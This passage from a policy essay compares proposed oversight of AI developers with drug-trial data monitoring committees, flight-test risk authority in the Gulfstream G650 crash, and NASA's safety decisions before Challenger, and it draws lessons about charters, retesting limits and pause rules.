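An outside audit could also come too late to inform a release decision. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a model and its safeguards change. They recommend periodic reviews of governance, which changes slowly, and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

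All of this would need many more qualified auditors than exist now. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits but delayed them until 2030 so that the new auditing industry could grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law dropped the audit requirement, and with it a deadline that would have given people a reason to enter the profession.

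## Data monitoring committees in drug trials

Audits of AI developers tend to happen after a release, whereas drug companies bring in outsiders while a trial is still running and patients can still be protected. In most large trials of treatments for serious disease, a data monitoring committee (DMC), also called a data and safety monitoring board, reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the company whether to continue. The committee cannot stop a trial itself, but in December 2006 Pfizer ended its most promising project within about a day of a committee's advice to stop the trial.

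### Who sees the results and who decides

An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health introduced the idea of data monitoring committees in 1967. Somebody had to check on patients during a trial, but the people who designed and ran it could not be fully objective about its early results.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, wrote the most recent American account of how these committees should work, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). It is a draft, and the FDA still listed it as not in effect in July 2026, so the agency's 2006 guidance stands for now. The National Institutes of Health is also revising its policy and was asking for public comments in November 2026, according to the CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

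The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, appoints the data monitoring committee, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee. Most members are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. Apart from their fee, they should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, since they may find it hard to read the data fairly.

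A written charter sets out what the committee will review, when it will meet and what it can recommend. Members should agree to it before anyone analyses the results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter should also cover how the sponsor can remove a member or disband the committee, and how the sponsor will tell the FDA and explain its reasons. MF Global's chief risk officer had no comparable protection when the chief executive replaced him.

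At each meeting, a statistician independent of the sponsor presents the results by treatment group in a closed session attended only by that statistician and the committee's members. The sponsor's staff can join an open session on matters such as recruitment and missing data, but they do not learn which group is doing better. If they did, they might change the trial's goals to suit the drug, and doctors who heard that the drug was working might hesitate to enrol patients who might not receive it.

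The committee then recommends that the sponsor continue, change, pause or stop the trial. Most often it recommends continuing. When it wants a change, it should give its reasons and only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide.

The sponsor makes the final decision, so a DMC is advisory, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But DMC members do not work for the company they advise, and a regulator is likely to hear about their advice. If a recommendation is based on a safety finding, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report that finding to the FDA. Under the draft, sponsors should also inform the agency of every recommendation that concerns safety. A company that rejected a warning would have to defend that choice to the agency whose approval it needs.

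Committee members lose little if a trial stops, so they might be expected to stop too many. To counter this, the FDA has them look at benefits as well as harms. A side effect that would be unacceptable in an allergy drug may be tolerable in a cancer drug that keeps people alive, and a committee that saw only the side effects could not judge whether the benefits justified them.

American rules require a DMC only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. For other trials in which patients risk death or serious illness, the FDA "strongly recommends" one.

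### Why repeated looks need stricter limits

Suppose a drug has no effect on survival and the two groups are the same size. Each death is then equally likely to occur in either group, like the toss of a coin. After *n* deaths, the difference between the groups will typically be around √*n*, so statisticians divide the difference by that number:

*z* = (deaths on the drug − deaths in the control group) / √(total deaths).

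The result is measured in standard errors. A difference of 1.96 standard errors or more, in either direction, occurs by chance about 5% of the time. Researchers call that probability the p-value, and many treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

The more often a committee checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to mistake chance for a real effect. If it used the 5% significance limit at each of five evenly spaced checks, the results for a drug with no effect would cross the limit at some point in about 14% of trials. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, the committee needs a stricter limit at each check.

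Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used solution in 1979. With five looks, their limit at look *k* is about 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors. The table applies this limit to an imaginary trial that expects 500 deaths, with a look after every 100.

| Look | Deaths so far | Standard errors needed | p-value | Smallest split that crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 73 to 27 |
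| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 123 to 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 173 to 127 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 223 to 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 273 to 227 |

The required excess is 46 deaths at every look. That is a very demanding standard early on, when 46 is almost half of all deaths, and a fairly ordinary one at the end. The committee can look early without making the final analysis much stricter, because the last limit of 2.04 is close to the 1.96 that a single look would need.

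These limits suit decisions about whether a drug works well enough to end a trial early, but they are less suitable for decisions about harm. A committee that followed them strictly would continue the trial at the first look even if 70 patients had died on the drug and 30 in the control group. The FDA notes that committees usually demand less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping a trial.

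Whatever the limits are, the committee has to know which outcomes it is counting. Skovlund (1998), comparing two such methods, advised keeping planned interim analyses simple and usually limiting them to the trial's main outcome. Checking ten outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm much as checking one outcome ten times does.

### Torcetrapib: an expensive drug abandoned in a day

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with Lipitor, Pfizer's existing cholesterol drug, and half took Lipitor alone.

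*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported that after a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 25%, as its designers intended. Patients' blood pressure had also risen slightly. Anyone who judged the drug by cholesterol alone would have expected it to save lives.

The committee compared deaths in the two groups every month, and heart attacks, strokes and certain other outcomes every quarter, according to DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006). At the review that ended the trial, it counted 82 deaths among those taking torcetrapib and 51 among those taking Lipitor alone, in groups of about 7,500. The difference is 31 and the total is 133, so

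*z* = 31 / √133 ≈ 2.7.

The torcetrapib trial's limit for deaths was a p-value of 0.01. Lotufo (2006), in *Contar é simples, compreender é difícil*, reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* column in which two Dartmouth researchers put the actual p-value at 0.007. With two fewer deaths on torcetrapib, it would have been 0.011, and the trial would not have crossed the limit.

Pfizer's limit was the same at every look. With ten looks, a constant limit of about 0.01 keeps the overall risk of crossing by chance near 5%, and the risk rises somewhat with more looks. Under an O'Brien-Fleming limit, the trial could have continued. If the 133 deaths had come at the second of five looks, crossing that limit would have required an excess of more than 37 deaths, and about 7,500 people would have continued to take the drug.

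The rule was numerical but still left room for judgement. Philip Barter, who chaired the trial's steering committee, said that crossing the limit was meant to halt the trial automatically. When asked about a result just short of the limit, he replied, "I don't know what we would have done", and said they might have waited another month.

#### From the committee's call to the announcement

The committee's chair called Barter on the evening of Friday, December 1. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that Pfizer's chief scientist, John LaMattina, heard the news at 7 a.m. on Saturday. Senior executives were on a conference call by 8 a.m., and less than three hours later they had decided to stop. That afternoon the company began telling the hospitals and clinics running the trial, and shortly after 9 p.m. it announced the end of the whole torcetrapib programme.

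Two days before LaMattina's call, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, had told investors that the drug could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the results by group, so he was not hiding anything. A month earlier, the committee itself had found no reason to stop the trial, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

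Pfizer lost an investment of nearly $1 billion. When the stock market reopened, its shares fell 11%, cutting the company's value by $21.3 billion, according to the NZ Herald.

The design worked well partly because Pfizer had little left to gain by ignoring the advice, which limits how much credit the company deserves for its speed. Pfizer could not sell torcetrapib without FDA approval, and the agency was very unlikely to approve a heart drug that seemed to kill patients. By the time the executives met, the drug had already lost most of its commercial value. Continuing would have put more patients at risk and exposed Pfizer to blame, with little prospect of a product.

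#### Whether the committee waited too long

PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007) describes a *British Medical Journal* editorial in which two cardiologists, Gorm Boje Jensen and John Hampton, argued that the committee was right to continue until it had reasonable confidence that the drug was harmful. They rejected the possible criticism that 31 people died so that statisticians could be sure. The difference could still have been due to chance, they wrote, and stopping too soon might have denied a useful treatment to a very large number of people.

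The later analysis supports the decision to stop the trial, but the size of the harm is uncertain. Barter and colleagues estimated that torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58%, with a plausible range from 14% to 119%. Heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events rose by 25%.

The stronger criticism is that a limit on deaths alone ignores other evidence that points the same way. If deaths are just under the limit but heart attacks and blood pressure are also up, a committee that waits for deaths to cross the limit is relying on only one of three warnings. Committees therefore generally use statistical limits as guides and can recommend stopping a trial before it reaches them.

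### Rofecoxib: one signal, two explanations

In January 1999, Merck began a trial called VIGOR to test whether its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was easier on the stomach than an older one, naproxen. The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, about half on each drug. It had no placebo group, since patients in pain could hardly go without treatment for months.

Rofecoxib did cause about half as many serious stomach problems. But documents that emerged in later lawsuits show that in November 1999 the trial's monitoring committee saw 79 people on rofecoxib who had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. By the formula used above, that is

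*z* = 38 / √120 ≈ 3.5,

a stronger signal than the one that ended torcetrapib. The committee let the trial continue, and asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of the heart results.

Its members had some reasons to do so. The committee had been set up to watch for stomach problems, and the count mixed several kinds of event that specialists had not yet checked. Naproxen might also have been preventing heart attacks, since it makes blood less likely to clot, somewhat as aspirin does. In that case rofecoxib could be harmless, and the patients taking it were only missing a benefit.

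Without a placebo group, the trial could not show which explanation was right, but comparing the size of the difference with aspirin's effect could have helped. Naproxen would have had to prevent almost half of all deaths and serious heart problems to account for the whole difference. Aspirin prevents roughly a quarter of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in people at high risk. A protective effect from naproxen was therefore a poor explanation for the whole difference, though it might have explained part of it.

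The final results made the naproxen explanation even less convincing. When Merck's researchers published the trial in 2000, they reported 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. They left out three more on rofecoxib that occurred after the cut-off date for heart results, which was about a month earlier than the one for stomach results. With those three included, the count was 20 to 4, and naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the difference. According to Beasley Allen, a law firm that represented Vioxx patients, Merck gave the corresponding rates of 0.5% and 0.1% in a press release in February 2001, but had known about the extra heart attacks for months.

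The committee's chair also had financial ties to Merck. His family owned roughly $70,000 of its shares, and he agreed to a paid consulting contract with the company shortly before the trial ended. Nobody has shown that these ties affected his advice, and the shareholding was small compared with what Merck had at stake. But the choice between an alarming and a comforting explanation of the same evidence depends heavily on the judgement of the people making it. Under the FDA's 2024 draft, someone with those ties should not serve on the committee.

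Merck sold rofecoxib for more than four years after VIGOR ended. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the committee monitoring a trial against placebo recommended stopping that trial. In groups of about 1,300, 46 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. Naproxen, the comparison drug in VIGOR, could not explain this difference.

At least one other trial of rofecoxib had no committee. Merck was testing the drug in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems. In July 2001, it reported to the FDA 29 deaths among 1,067 people on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo, using a method that counted deaths during treatment, which made the risk look smaller. When the FDA asked questions that December, Merck disclosed that one of the studies had no monitoring board. The gap of 12 deaths is about 1.8 standard errors, and a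 committee might reasonably have kept monitoring it before acting, but no independent group was responsible for doing so.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine: a committee contradicts the sponsor

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mainly in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases recorded up to February 17.

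The trial's monitoring committee had seen later cases, which looked less favourable. It wrote to the company and US health officials that the announcement used outdated and potentially misleading data, and that the more recent figure was between 69% and 74%. Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government agency that had helped set up the trial, made the committee's concern public.

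AstraZeneca replied that it had used the cut-off date planned for its interim analysis. On March 25 it published a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The peer-reviewed results in September, based on 203 cases, put the vaccine's effectiveness at 74%.

The committee was right that the first figure, 79%, was out of date, and the final figure, 76%, fell at the top of the committee's range. But the difference was small. AstraZeneca's uncertainty range for the final figure was 68% to 82%, which included both 79% and the committee's entire range. The public dispute over a few percentage points may have reduced public trust in a good vaccine, in a month when several European countries had briefly suspended its use over blood clots.

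Still, AstraZeneca's committee could go to officials directly because the government had convened it to oversee several vaccine trials. A DMC doesn't ordinarily have that power. Under the FDA's draft, it reports to the sponsor or the sponsor's steering committee, and the agency asks the sponsor to arrange any conversation with members during a trial. If AstraZeneca had appointed its own committee in the usual way, the members might have had to choose between staying silent and breaching confidentiality.

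### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could appoint a similar committee for each major model, with specialists in biology and cybersecurity. Members would have no shares in the company, no consulting work for it and no job at a rival. Finding them would be difficult, because many of the people who understand the evidence work for AI companies or hope to. In medicine, the FDA also warns that too strict a definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. It suggests limiting what people with ties may see and do instead of excluding them.

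The committee would also need its own analyst. OpenAI's board committee has a broad right to information but no known staff to examine it. In a drug trial, a statistician does this work from the full data and answers members' questions without going through the sponsor. An analyst for an AI model would need the individual test transcripts, including the refusals, and enough access to run further tests.

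The charter is probably the most useful thing for AI developers to copy. OpenAI replaced tests and set new thresholds for the highest level of biological danger when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. It may have had excellent scientific reasons, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had seen Astra's scores when the company made those choices. If a committee had agreed to the tests and thresholds beforehand, the company could still have changed them, but it would have had to do so openly and explain why.

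A charter should also limit retesting. In a drug trial, repeated looks at the data mainly create false alarms. At an AI developer, repeated testing can instead let a dangerous model pass, if staff respond to each worrying result by adjusting the safeguards and testing again until it does. Suppose each round of tests has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the adjustments achieve nothing. If the rounds are independent, the chance that the model passes at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The charter shouldn't ban retesting, because developers need to fix problems and check the repairs. But it could require a higher standard at each new attempt, or fresh tests that nobody had used while making the repair.

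The charter could also name an official the committee may contact if the company publishes something the evidence contradicts. AstraZeneca's experience suggests that committees should use this right sparingly. Even if used sparingly, the right would be a large change from current practice, in which Anthropic could veto publication of one of METR's reviews.

A committee that meets monthly would not help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the main intrusion lasted three days. It is suited to deciding whether to widen access to a model over weeks or months.

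### What AI evaluations lack

The 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib meant little until the monitoring committee compared them with the 51 in the control group. Most dangerous-capability evaluations have no control group, so evaluators can only compare the results with a threshold that people chose.

Trials of whether AI helps novices do have a control group, but they record very few successes. In the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, only nine people across both groups completed the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was a third of a standard error. If AI doubled the success rate, a trial would need about 40 successes with AI and 20 without to cross torcetrapib's limit. At the success rate of that study's control group, this would take about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Such a trial is possible, but the models it tested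 might be obsolete before it ended.

AI evaluators also have no outcome as clear as a death to count, so they rely on substitute measures, which can mislead. The drug torcetrapib improved cholesterol as intended, but more of the people taking it died than of those who weren't. Cardiologists were misled even though they had decades of research linking cholesterol to heart disease. Nobody has comparable evidence linking a score on a protein-prediction test to the risk of an epidemic, so a high score could overstate or understate the danger.

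Specialists also disagree about which outcomes matter. The torcetrapib committee could use a rule about deaths because everyone involved accepted that a heart drug should not increase them. VIGOR's committee had no equally clear rule for heart problems, and its members debated what the figures meant after seeing them. An AI committee would more often be in that position, at least until developers and outside experts agree on a few outcomes that would justify stopping.

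A staged release could provide some of the missing data. A developer could give a model to a small group of customers and count confirmed cases in which someone got past its safeguards. It could agree in advance to stop adding customers if the count reached a certain number. If it introduced a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of the customers first, the other half would serve as a control group. The counts would measure common misuse better than the risk of a rare catastrophe, but they would give a committee firmer evidence to monitor than a benchmark score.

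A committee's advice would still have less influence at an AI company than it did at Pfizer. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, so a warning from its committee destroys much of the product's value at once. An American AI developer needs no such approval and could still legally sell its model after receiving the same warning.

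## Flight test authority: the Gulfstream G650 accident

Flight testers make as many decisions as they can before a test, because a pilot may have two seconds to think about a worrying result, while a committee overseeing a drug trial may have a month. People outside the test team review the plan, and a manager or commander approves it. Once the test begins, anyone on the crew or in the control room can stop it.

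These protections work less well against a danger the team thinks it has already explained. On April 2, 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, and all four people on board died. Two earlier G650 test flights had included an unexpected roll, and the team had found a reassuring explanation each time.

### How flight testing divides authority

Pilots fly from test cards, which describe each manoeuvre step by step. A safety plan lists the hazards and sets limits, such as a maximum nose angle. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and takes part in some of their test flights. Under the FAA's order for those flights, *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), crews should agree beforehand on "knock-it-off" criteria for stopping a test and on who will call a halt. The FAA first published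 the order in the late 1990s after a fatal accident involving one of its flight testers, according to the talk *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*.

Testers rate each hazard by its likelihood and severity. In one of the FAA's sample charts, a hazard that could destroy the aircraft makes a test high-risk if it occurs infrequently and medium-risk if it occurs rarely. The rating determines who must approve the test. The US Air Force Test Center (2022) has a similar system for military tests:

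| Risk | Who approves at the FAA | Who approves at the Air Force Test Center |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The project's pilot or flight test engineer | Squadron commander |
| Medium | A flight safety officer, or a pilot or engineer who did not help to write the risk plan | Group commander |
| High | Manager of a flight test section | The Center's commander, who may delegate to a wing commander |

The FAA sets how senior the approver must be according to the risk before safeguards, so a team cannot avoid a senior reviewer by being optimistic about its safeguards. The Air Force uses the risk that remains after safeguards, which makes independent review of them more important. Its reviewers must not have a vested interest in the test's success. The chair of the safety review board must be outside the control of the organisation running the test and have a direct line to the commander. The board recommends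 a risk level and the commander decides. Approval requires the commander's signature, so silence never counts as approval.

The FAA lets any member of the ground or flight crew stop a test if they feel that continuing is too risky. If it becomes clear that the team underestimated the risk, they should end the test and reassess before trying again.

Gulfstream did not have to follow any of these rules in April 2011. The current versions came later, and the company was still running its own development tests, over which the FAA has no formal authority. Gulfstream did use the FAA's method of rating risks.

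### A promised runway length

Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off within about 6,000 feet of runway. Reaching a higher speed uses more runway, so the guarantee required the aircraft to be flying no faster than a target speed when it reached a height of 35 feet with one engine out.

Gulfstream's target take-off speeds were too low. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, found that Gulfstream had set them at the lowest speed that regulations allowed. The company assumed that the G650 could fly the take-off at that speed because an earlier model had, although the FAA had since changed the formula for the minimum speed. After the accident, Gulfstream recalculated the target for the same conditions and raised it from 135 to 150 knots.

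On February 11, 2011, two vice presidents heard that the aircraft kept exceeding its target speeds. Staff thought pilots could solve the problem by changing how they raised the nose. Two days later, a team in Birmingham, Alabama, tried pulling back harder on the controls. The best technique required 70 to 75 pounds of force, close to the legal maximum of 75, and still left the aircraft about 3 knots too fast. The lead flight test engineer said pulling harder would only make things worse. The pilot agreed, "unless you make your V2 faster", meaning the target speed, but nobody formally considered raising it.

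### Two rolls and their explanations

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It stalls at a smaller angle close to the ground than higher up. Gulfstream estimated from wind-tunnel tests and experience with earlier aircraft that the difference for the G650 was 2 degrees, but it was actually about 3.

The first warning came on November 16, 2010, when the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lift-off. The team on site repeated the test successfully, then discussed the roll informally and blamed it on the pilot raising the nose 3 degrees further than planned. At a briefing later that month, the pilot showed colleagues data in which the angle of attack had peaked at 11.5 degrees, below the 12.2 degrees at which Gulfstream expected a stall. Nobody at the briefing considered whether the aircraft had stalled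 at a lower angle than expected.

On March 14, 2011, with a different pilot flying, the aircraft again rolled 8 degrees to the right. While still in the cockpit, the pilots correctly attributed the roll to a stall, and the lead flight test engineer was also worried about a stall. But he and the senior test pilot then saw in the data that the angle of attack had been 11.5 degrees, and they did not expect a stall below 13. They concluded that the aircraft had been disturbed sideways, and that the roll was worse because the yaw damper, which steadies the nose from side to side, was switched off. They agreed to stop these take-off tests until the yaw damper was working again.

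They had therefore used their authority to stop the tests, but for the wrong reason. Repairing the yaw damper removed the supposed cause, so the tests could resume. The engineer had also used the predicted stall angle to reject evidence that the prediction was wrong.

Explaining each roll separately also hid how strongly the two together counted against the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer is initially 90% confident in the predicted stall angle. A take-off with the nose too high has a 5% chance of producing such a roll if the prediction is right, and a 50% chance if it is wrong. The first roll should reduce the engineer's confidence to 47%, and the second to 8%. An engineer who attributes one roll to the pilot and the other to the yaw damper will still be 90% confident.

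The team's mistake is easier to understand without hindsight. The aircraft recovered both times without touching the ground, and the nose really had been too high. Technical sources also disagreed about how much lift a wing can produce near the ground.

But the same mistaken prediction also weakened the stall warning. In March 2011, the lead engineer reduced the adjustment for flying near the ground from 2 degrees to 1.6. Because stall warnings were interrupting tests, he and the chief flight test engineer also raised the angle that triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls to warn of a stall. On the day of the accident, they expected a stall at 13.1 degrees and had set the warning at 12.3, but the wing stalled at 11.2. Even the previous setting, equivalent to 11.6 degrees, would have been too high to warn the pilots in time.

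### The last take-offs

On April 2, the aircraft exceeded its target speed by 4 to 12 knots on each of the first 11 take-offs. To reduce the excess, the pilots held the nose at the planned 9 degrees for less and less time before raising it further.

The day before, the lead engineer had told the team to abort if the nose reached 11 degrees in the initial phase of the take-off. The test cards did not include this limit. The nose had to rise above 11 degrees eventually for the aircraft to climb at the right speed, and pilots and engineers at Gulfstream disagreed about when it could.

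On the tenth take-off, the nose reached 11 degrees about half a second after lift-off. An engineer following the test from the telemetry trailer radioed that "pitch is a little high". The captain replied that they were trying to reach the target speed, and the tests continued. Nobody in the trailer had the job of watching the limit and calling a halt.

On the twelfth take-off, the crew reduced the right engine to idle to simulate a failure, and the captain raised the nose past 9 degrees without pausing. The right wing stalled. The stick shaker activated 1.7 seconds later, and almost immediately the wingtip hit the runway. The aircraft slid into a concrete structure and caught fire. The two pilots and two flight test engineers survived the impact but died from smoke and burns.

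### Who could have halted the programme

The four people on board could have refused to fly, and they had a strong reason to, since they would bear the worst of any accident. In the earlier model, a decider who bears a large share of the harm, *h*, should be cautious. That did not protect this crew, because they had underestimated the probability of harm, *p*. Staff at an AI developer usually bear a much smaller share of the harm, so they could be just as overconfident and have less personal reason to question their confidence.

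Gulfstream's safety review board might have taken a fresh look at the rolls. It had approved no exemption from further review, and the company's manual described risk assessment as a continuing cycle. The board met in October 2010 with about 30 employees, including the four who later died, and discussed hazards and procedures. The hazard analysis for take-offs with one engine out did not list a low-altitude stall or an unexpected roll, though rolls had occurred on two earlier Gulfstream models.

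Staff could have reconvened the board after a roll, but no procedure required it and nobody did. The director of flight test, who chaired the board, learned of the March roll only a few days before the accident. The vice president in charge of the G650 programme and the senior vice president above him could both have slowed the programme, but they had not heard about either roll.

The NTSB also compared the G650 with Gulfstream's earlier GIV and GV jets. After those aircraft rolled unexpectedly during certification tests, the company analyzed the events in detail. It found that the GIV's wing had stalled near the ground at an angle of attack 2 degrees lower than in free air. Gulfstream's chief test pilot thought the earlier events might have received more attention because the FAA took part in the tests. His view supports having an outsider present, but those events were also harder to dismiss,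 because the GIV's wingtip hit the runway and the GV landed hard.

### Schedule pressure

Gulfstream had until September 28, 2011 to certify the G650 under its original application. If it missed the deadline, the aircraft would have to meet some newer safety rules. The company had also publicly committed to certification by the third quarter and first deliveries by the end of the year.

The lead flight test engineer for the whole G650 programme told senior managers that the schedule left no room for problems, and said that they accepted the risk. A director admitted that managers had avoided extending the schedule because "people would take it a little bit easier". On March 31, two days before the crash, the FAA refused to let Gulfstream split one certification step in two to save time. The agency called the schedule "overly aggressive" and suggested that the company prepare to ask for an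 extension.

The pressure affected safety partly through the workload of the engineer who led the take-off tests. He planned and ran them, analysed the data and wrote the reports. Gulfstream's manual divided this work between different engineers, but nobody had updated the manual in more than 12 years, and the company no longer followed that division. About a week before the accident, he finished a draft report on the aircraft's lowest possible take-off speeds. The data would have helped show that the target speeds were too low, but the group that set the targets did not review the draft until a month after the crash. Gulfstream did not require the analysis to be complete before the next tests began.

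Gulfstream denied that schedule pressure contributed to the accident, but conceded that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions or point out odd behaviour by the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that the company lacked procedures strong enough to counteract schedule pressure. It is hard to prove that more time would have changed any one decision, but the choice to keep changing the pilots' technique instead of investigating the target takeoff speeds fits the NTSB's explanation well.

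### What changed afterwards

Gulfstream suspended its take-off and landing performance tests until December 2011. The FAA certified the G650 in September 2012, more than 11 months after the original deadline. The company kept its runway guarantee even after replacing the unsafe speed targets with higher ones, partly by increasing maximum engine thrust by 5%.

Gulfstream began calculating take-off speeds with a computer simulation and comparing the aircraft's behaviour with simulations at the test site. If the aircraft performed worse than predicted and staff could not immediately find and fix the cause, testing would stop until they could explain it. The company also added low-altitude stalls to its hazard analysis, updated its manual and changed the stall warning to account for height above the ground.

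In September 2011, Gulfstream created the post of aviation safety officer, who reports directly to the company's president and oversees safety processes in flight testing and flight operations. Three safety managers work under the officer. This reporting line lets the officer bypass managers running an aircraft programme, but the president also wants that programme to finish on time. The NTSB's description of the job does not include a power to stop tests. Gulfstream may also be tempted to cut the post in quiet periods. It abolished an earlier position, chief safety officer, in 2002 because, according to a senior vice president, there was not enough work.

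The Board made ten recommendations. It asked the FAA to warn manufacturers that they might be overestimating stall angles near the ground, and to work with the Flight Test Safety Committee, an independent industry body, on guidance for running tests and managing their safety. It wanted airports to have rescue crews ready for high-risk flights. It asked Gulfstream to share what it learned and to commission an outside audit before its next major certification programme, in case the company forgot the lessons. None of the recommendations would give the FAA authority over development tests, so manufacturers would still decide when to stop and restart them.

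### Checking the explanation before restarting

The Air Force Test Center's current instruction addresses the weakness that the G650 accident exposed. Its definition of an "unexpected test event" includes a result worse than predicted, or a hazard whose cause nobody fully understands. After such an event, the team must pause the test and consult a safety officer from outside the project. If the officer confirms the event, only the commander who approved the test, or someone more senior, can authorise the team to resume. Unrelated tests may continue if the team and the safety officer agree.

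Even this rule might not have saved the G650's crew. It depends on the team recognising that something unexpected has happened, and the team's written account of the cause may rest on "either analysis or hypothesis". A safety officer who trusted Gulfstream's predicted stall angle could have accepted the yaw damper explanation. But the officer could also have asked why the pilots had first suspected a stall, and requested a proper analysis. According to the NTSB, the data from the two earlier flights were enough to reveal the error without another take-off.

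OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its tests after the server failure that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Its later 30-minute pause rule does not cover restarts.

An AI developer could require testers to write down their expected result before each risky test. If a model behaved more dangerously than predicted, related tests would pause until someone outside the team had checked its explanation. The person who approved the test would decide whether to restart it. The checker should ask what evidence would distinguish the reassuring explanation from the alarming one. At Gulfstream, engineers could have calculated the forces on the aircraft from its recorded movements, as they did after the accident, and seen that the wing had stalled.

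Such a rule would make an AI developer pause more often than the Air Force does, because new models often surprise their testers. The developer could limit the rule to surprises that involve severe harm or a failed safeguard, and let other work continue. The developer would still need enough qualified people outside the test team to check explanations quickly. Otherwise, staff under pressure to launch would soon classify surprises as expected.

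## NASA's independent technical authority

Gulfstream's new safety officer can take a problem to the company's president but has no known power to stop a test. NASA went further after it lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts. It gave some engineers, known as technical authorities, the right to withhold approval for a dangerous step, and made them independent of the managers responsible for a project's cost and schedule.

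Before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers had doubts that they could not prove, and managers treated the lack of proof as permission to continue. In August 2024, NASA had similarly unclear evidence about Boeing's Starliner capsule and refused to let its crew fly home in it. The technical authority NASA created after Columbia may deserve some of the credit, but NASA also remembered both accidents and had another capsule that could bring the crew home.

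### The night before Challenger's launch

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint between segments kept hot gas from leaking out. On a flight in January 1985, with the rings at 53°F, soot blew past the first ring in two joints. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using cold rings to sealing a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

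On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F for Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers explained their concern about the cold to NASA by telephone that evening, and Robert Lund, their vice-president, recommended against launching below 53°F. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes the participants' later accounts of the call.

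George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice against launching. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He argued that with such a limit, the shuttle might not fly until April. But Hardy said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection, so in practice Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice.

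Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of it. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation.

Lund testified that he had ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their advice to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. Whatever his motives were, Thiokol was poorly placed to hold a veto over NASA's schedule because it depended on NASA for business.

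The officials in charge of the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell them. At about 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the matter should be decided at his own level because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints.

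Mulloy also had the power to waive a formal constraint on launches, which NASA had imposed in July 1985 after serious seal damage on an earlier flight. He waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

### What the temperature records showed

During the call, people on both sides compared the flight at 53°F with one in October 1985 at 75°F, which also had soot past the rings. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA considered the data inconclusive because the second-worst leak had come at about the highest temperature. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

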